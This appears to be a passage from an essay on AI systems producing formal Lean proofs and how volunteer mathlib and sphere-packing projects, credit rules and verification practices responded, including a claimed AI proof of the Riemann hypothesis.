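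Loeffler's argument about modular forms, which Gauss had formalized, shows in a few lines that this last form is zero. The group for level 2 has index 3, so multiplying the three transformed versions of the form gives a level-one form of weight 3 × 2 = 6 that still vanishes at infinity. That product is Δ times a form of weight 6 − 12 = −6, and the only form of negative weight is zero. Anthropic's code may take this step differently. Still, Math, Inc. had deleted a lemma as unnecessary for sphere packing, and the idea behind it also helps to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This kind of reuse is the usual argument for building a library.

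Anthropic's model followed an exposition of the Wiles and Taylor proof from 1995. To apply Ribet's theorem, it also had to rule out certain special points on the Frey curve, and it did this for primes of 17 and above by formalizing part of Barry Mazur's work. Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Taylor and others. Lean has therefore certified that the theorem is true, but anyone who wanted the modern methods in a library would still need the proof that Buzzard's project set out to formalize.

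Buzzard's cheerful reaction is good evidence that being scooped need not end badly, but it is weaker evidence about his volunteers, who may have cared more about getting there first. AI had already surprised Buzzard more than once that year. In 2025 he and Richard Hill ran a summer school on formalizing class field theory, a central part of number theory. A year later they had nearly finished the simpler, local half, which was the PhD project of Buzzard's student Edison Xie. The global half had seemed a fantasy. In June, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, guided ChatGPT in producing a complete formalization of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Buzzard thought some of the code was horrible and some of it decent, but it changed his idea of what was possible. A student choosing a thesis in formalization now has to guess what a model will be able to do by the time the thesis is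 finished.

### Other people's plans

Loeffler stayed in the field after Gauss overtook his own argument about modular forms. In the slides for his April talk, he calls Gauss's code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)" and announces a new project with Birkbeck and another mathematician, David Angdinata. They plan to formalize Heegner points, which are points that number theorists construct on elliptic curves using modular forms.

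Loeffler also describes a problem for which a certificate would be very useful because, unlike with Viazovska's theorem, the experts disagree in print. Some of his research depends on a formula that relates two kinds of functions attached to modular forms. In 2015 a mathematician named Fütterer noticed that the literature contains two contradictory versions. About half the papers use each one, and Loeffler does not know which is wrong. He thinks that formalizing enough of the theory to settle which sign is correct "might just be possible".

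Loeffler's experience also explains why cleaning up Gauss's code is slow. Mathematicians freely treat a two-by-two matrix of whole numbers as a matrix of fractions or real numbers. In Lean these are different kinds of object, and each conversion adds an arrow to the formula, so a matrix g can end up as ↑↑↑↑g. He found that proving results for more general matrices from the start solved this. Gauss had instead defined the width of a cusp only for whole-number matrices. To fix this, a person has to restate the lemma and repair every proof that used the old version, which takes more judgment than shortening the lemma.

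The overall numbers show no sign of people deserting Lean. The June overview by Lean lists more than 750 contributors and 270,000 theorems. Math, Inc. had said in March that more than 600 people had written mathlib. The two counts may not cover the same thing, and a running total cannot fall when somebody leaves. Comparing the number of volunteers active each month before and after February would better test Massot's forecast that AI companies would leave a wasteland.

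People in the projects described here changed tasks, which suggests a milder effect. The sphere-packing volunteers edited code that Gauss had written, most of those in Kontorovich and Tao's project moved from the strong prime number theorem to estimates with explicit constants, and Loeffler and Birkbeck went on to Heegner points. All these projects had experienced leaders who could find other worthwhile work.

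### Rules for companies and contributors

The sphere-packing team's February rules are the most practical to come out of the episode. The team asked contributors to keep AI-written code small enough to review and to name the AI system that wrote it, and asked the company to keep updating its own drafts. The February plan has no rule about warning the maintainers before a company starts a large run, although the failure to warn them was the problem in January.

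The team also took advice on AI policy from Avigad's Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which Hariharan and colleagues thank in their paper without saying what it recommended. Mathlib's human reviewers must approve everything that goes in. This protects the library regardless of what contributors disclose, but it also means that AI systems can produce code much faster than mathlib can take it.

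Another rule does address companies finishing other people's work. Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* adds the three-dimensional theorem to a public set of problems stated in Lean. It leaves out the eight-dimensional case because of a "dedicated-external-project rule" and refers readers to the repository that Hariharan and his colleagues run. Anyone searching the set for a challenge, including an AI company, will therefore not find a problem that a team has already taken on.

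If Math, Inc. had picked its test from a list like this, it would have left the sphere-packing volunteers alone. But the rule doesn't apply outside the list. A company can still download any public repository, and a famous unfinished project is an attractive test because people have already written the definitions and divided the proof into steps.

The Leiden Declaration, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* dates to June, is broader but not binding. It asks for transparency, which on any ordinary reading would include telling volunteers that you are about to attempt everything on their list. But the declaration can only embarrass a company that keeps quiet, and a company that wants to surprise its competitors has a commercial reason to do so.

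### The autumn of formal proofs

By the time mathematicians began to agree on such rules, AI companies were producing new theorems much faster than anyone was tidying the old ones. OpenAI said each of the ten results it announced in August cost less than $2,000. It did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

About 45% of the more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with proofs that a computer could check, the Xena Project blog reported in November. That left roughly 400 for people to check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error.

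In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that month that both proofs came with Lean versions. Theorists could read a proof to understand the result and run the code to be certain of it.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the most famous result of the autumn, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he posted a four-page note and the source code, but no paper. The code was about 17 million lines of Lean, more than eight times Math, Inc.'s estimate for the whole of mathlib.

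The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have real part ½. If so, the count of primes up to any number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

The Lean community confirmed the proof within a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks matched four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before:

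- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Hariharan's team had made similar checks in February on a proof less than a hundredth of the size. None of these checks requires anyone to follow the argument, so checking 17 million lines took no longer than a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code independently.

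The first question was easy to answer because people had done the work years earlier. The formula that usually introduces the zeta function makes sense only where the real part is greater than 1, and the zeros that the hypothesis concerns lie outside that region. To state the hypothesis in Lean, somebody had to extend the function to the rest of the complex plane and exclude exactly the trivial zeros. Loeffler lists the extended zeta function and a precise statement of the hypothesis among the results of his work with Michael Stoll in 2024 and 2025. The community checked Alpöge's code against the statement in mathlib. If Claude had supplied its own version of the zeta function, readers would have had to study that first.

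Mathlib helped with more than the statement. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a Lean community announcement that mathlib is the only library the code directly depends on. Volunteers' slow, meticulous work on mathlib made it possible to confirm the AI proof in a day.

### Bessis's scenario

In the spring, Bessis imagined a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long for anyone to read. He was right about that much, and it happened sooner than most people would have guessed. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes, a Quanta Magazine writer, expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it.

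Alpöge said that an ordinary write-up of the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would run to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Reading that much at 50 pages a day would take more than three years. Alpöge added that he had made no effort to keep the proof short, and wrote "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

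If he wins that bet, Myers was right to suspect in February that bloat would multiply from one level of a theory to the next. A win would also help anyone hoping to understand the proof, because the necessary part might be short enough for people to read.

In other ways, the complaints about Gauss do not fit the Riemann proof well. Avigad's objection to the sphere-packing certificate does not apply, because the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years and mathematicians badly wanted to know whether it was true. The proof also needed more human guidance than the October manuscripts. Kakaes contrasts the months that Alpöge spent guiding Claude with those manuscripts, most of which came from a single prompt.

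On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written his own proof of the hypothesis by hand. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. People could read Masullo's argument, but they couldn't be confident that it was right. Alpöge's proof was harder to read, but it had a certificate, and within a day mathematicians had far more reason to trust it.

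Aaronson wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected it to take years to distill the ideas in the Riemann proof. Filippo Nuccio, one of the critics of Gauss's code in 2025, said that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Other number theorists were already discussing what its new ideas might make possible. These first responses suggest that mathematicians will try hard to understand the proof and not stop at the certificate as Bessis had feared they would.

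### Who gets credit for the cleanup

They will try partly because success would make them famous. Bessis had argued that nobody gains much by explaining a proof already credited to someone else, but this is very unlikely to hold for the Riemann hypothesis. Turning Alpöge's code into an argument that number theorists could teach would be one of the most valuable pieces of work in the subject, and hiring committees would notice.

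Sphere packing is a harder case because Viazovska's paper and the blueprint already explained the theorem well. Improving Gauss's code makes it easier to reuse but does not reveal why the theorem is true. Hariharan and his colleagues dealt with this partly through their authorship rule. A volunteer who edits one of Gauss's lemmas is listed as an author of the new pull request, with Gauss as co-author, but anyone who replaces Gauss's proof with a new one can leave Gauss out.

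This is fair, but it gives a volunteer who wants sole credit a reason to redo work that was already correct. When maintainers review the new version, they have to judge whether it is an improvement, as Radziwill's bound was in the prime number project, or an unnecessary second proof.

The team also offered its members publications. It has promised a longer paper with a complete account of what it learned, to appear once the project is finished. This is a sensible incentive because the members get the paper only if somebody does the cleanup. It can reward a small group that stays to the end, but it does little for a newcomer who shortens a few lemmas and leaves.

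There has also been some funding, for different kinds of work. Hariharan and colleagues thank G-Research for the packathons, DARPA, the American defense research agency, supported the development of Gauss, and a philanthropic fund supported research on autoformalization at EPFL. A company or agency that pays for a large formal proof could set aside part of the budget for people to turn it into library code, instead of relying on volunteers' goodwill. None of these remedies changes what mathematics departments count when they hire, which was Avigad's main complaint.

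Arguments over credit have also spread from formalization to new theorems. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents working under mathematicians at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, solving another of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. People argued about who deserved the credit, because a long program of earlier research had made the result possible. The sphere-packing team had been able to make the same point about its definitions and blueprint before the announcement went out.

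Most AI proofs will not attract that kind of argument or a team of volunteers. OpenAI's October release alone covered hundreds of problems, most of them known only to specialists. If the proof of a minor result is correct but badly written, the person best able to improve it is probably someone who had hoped to solve the problem and now has the least to gain from improving the proof.
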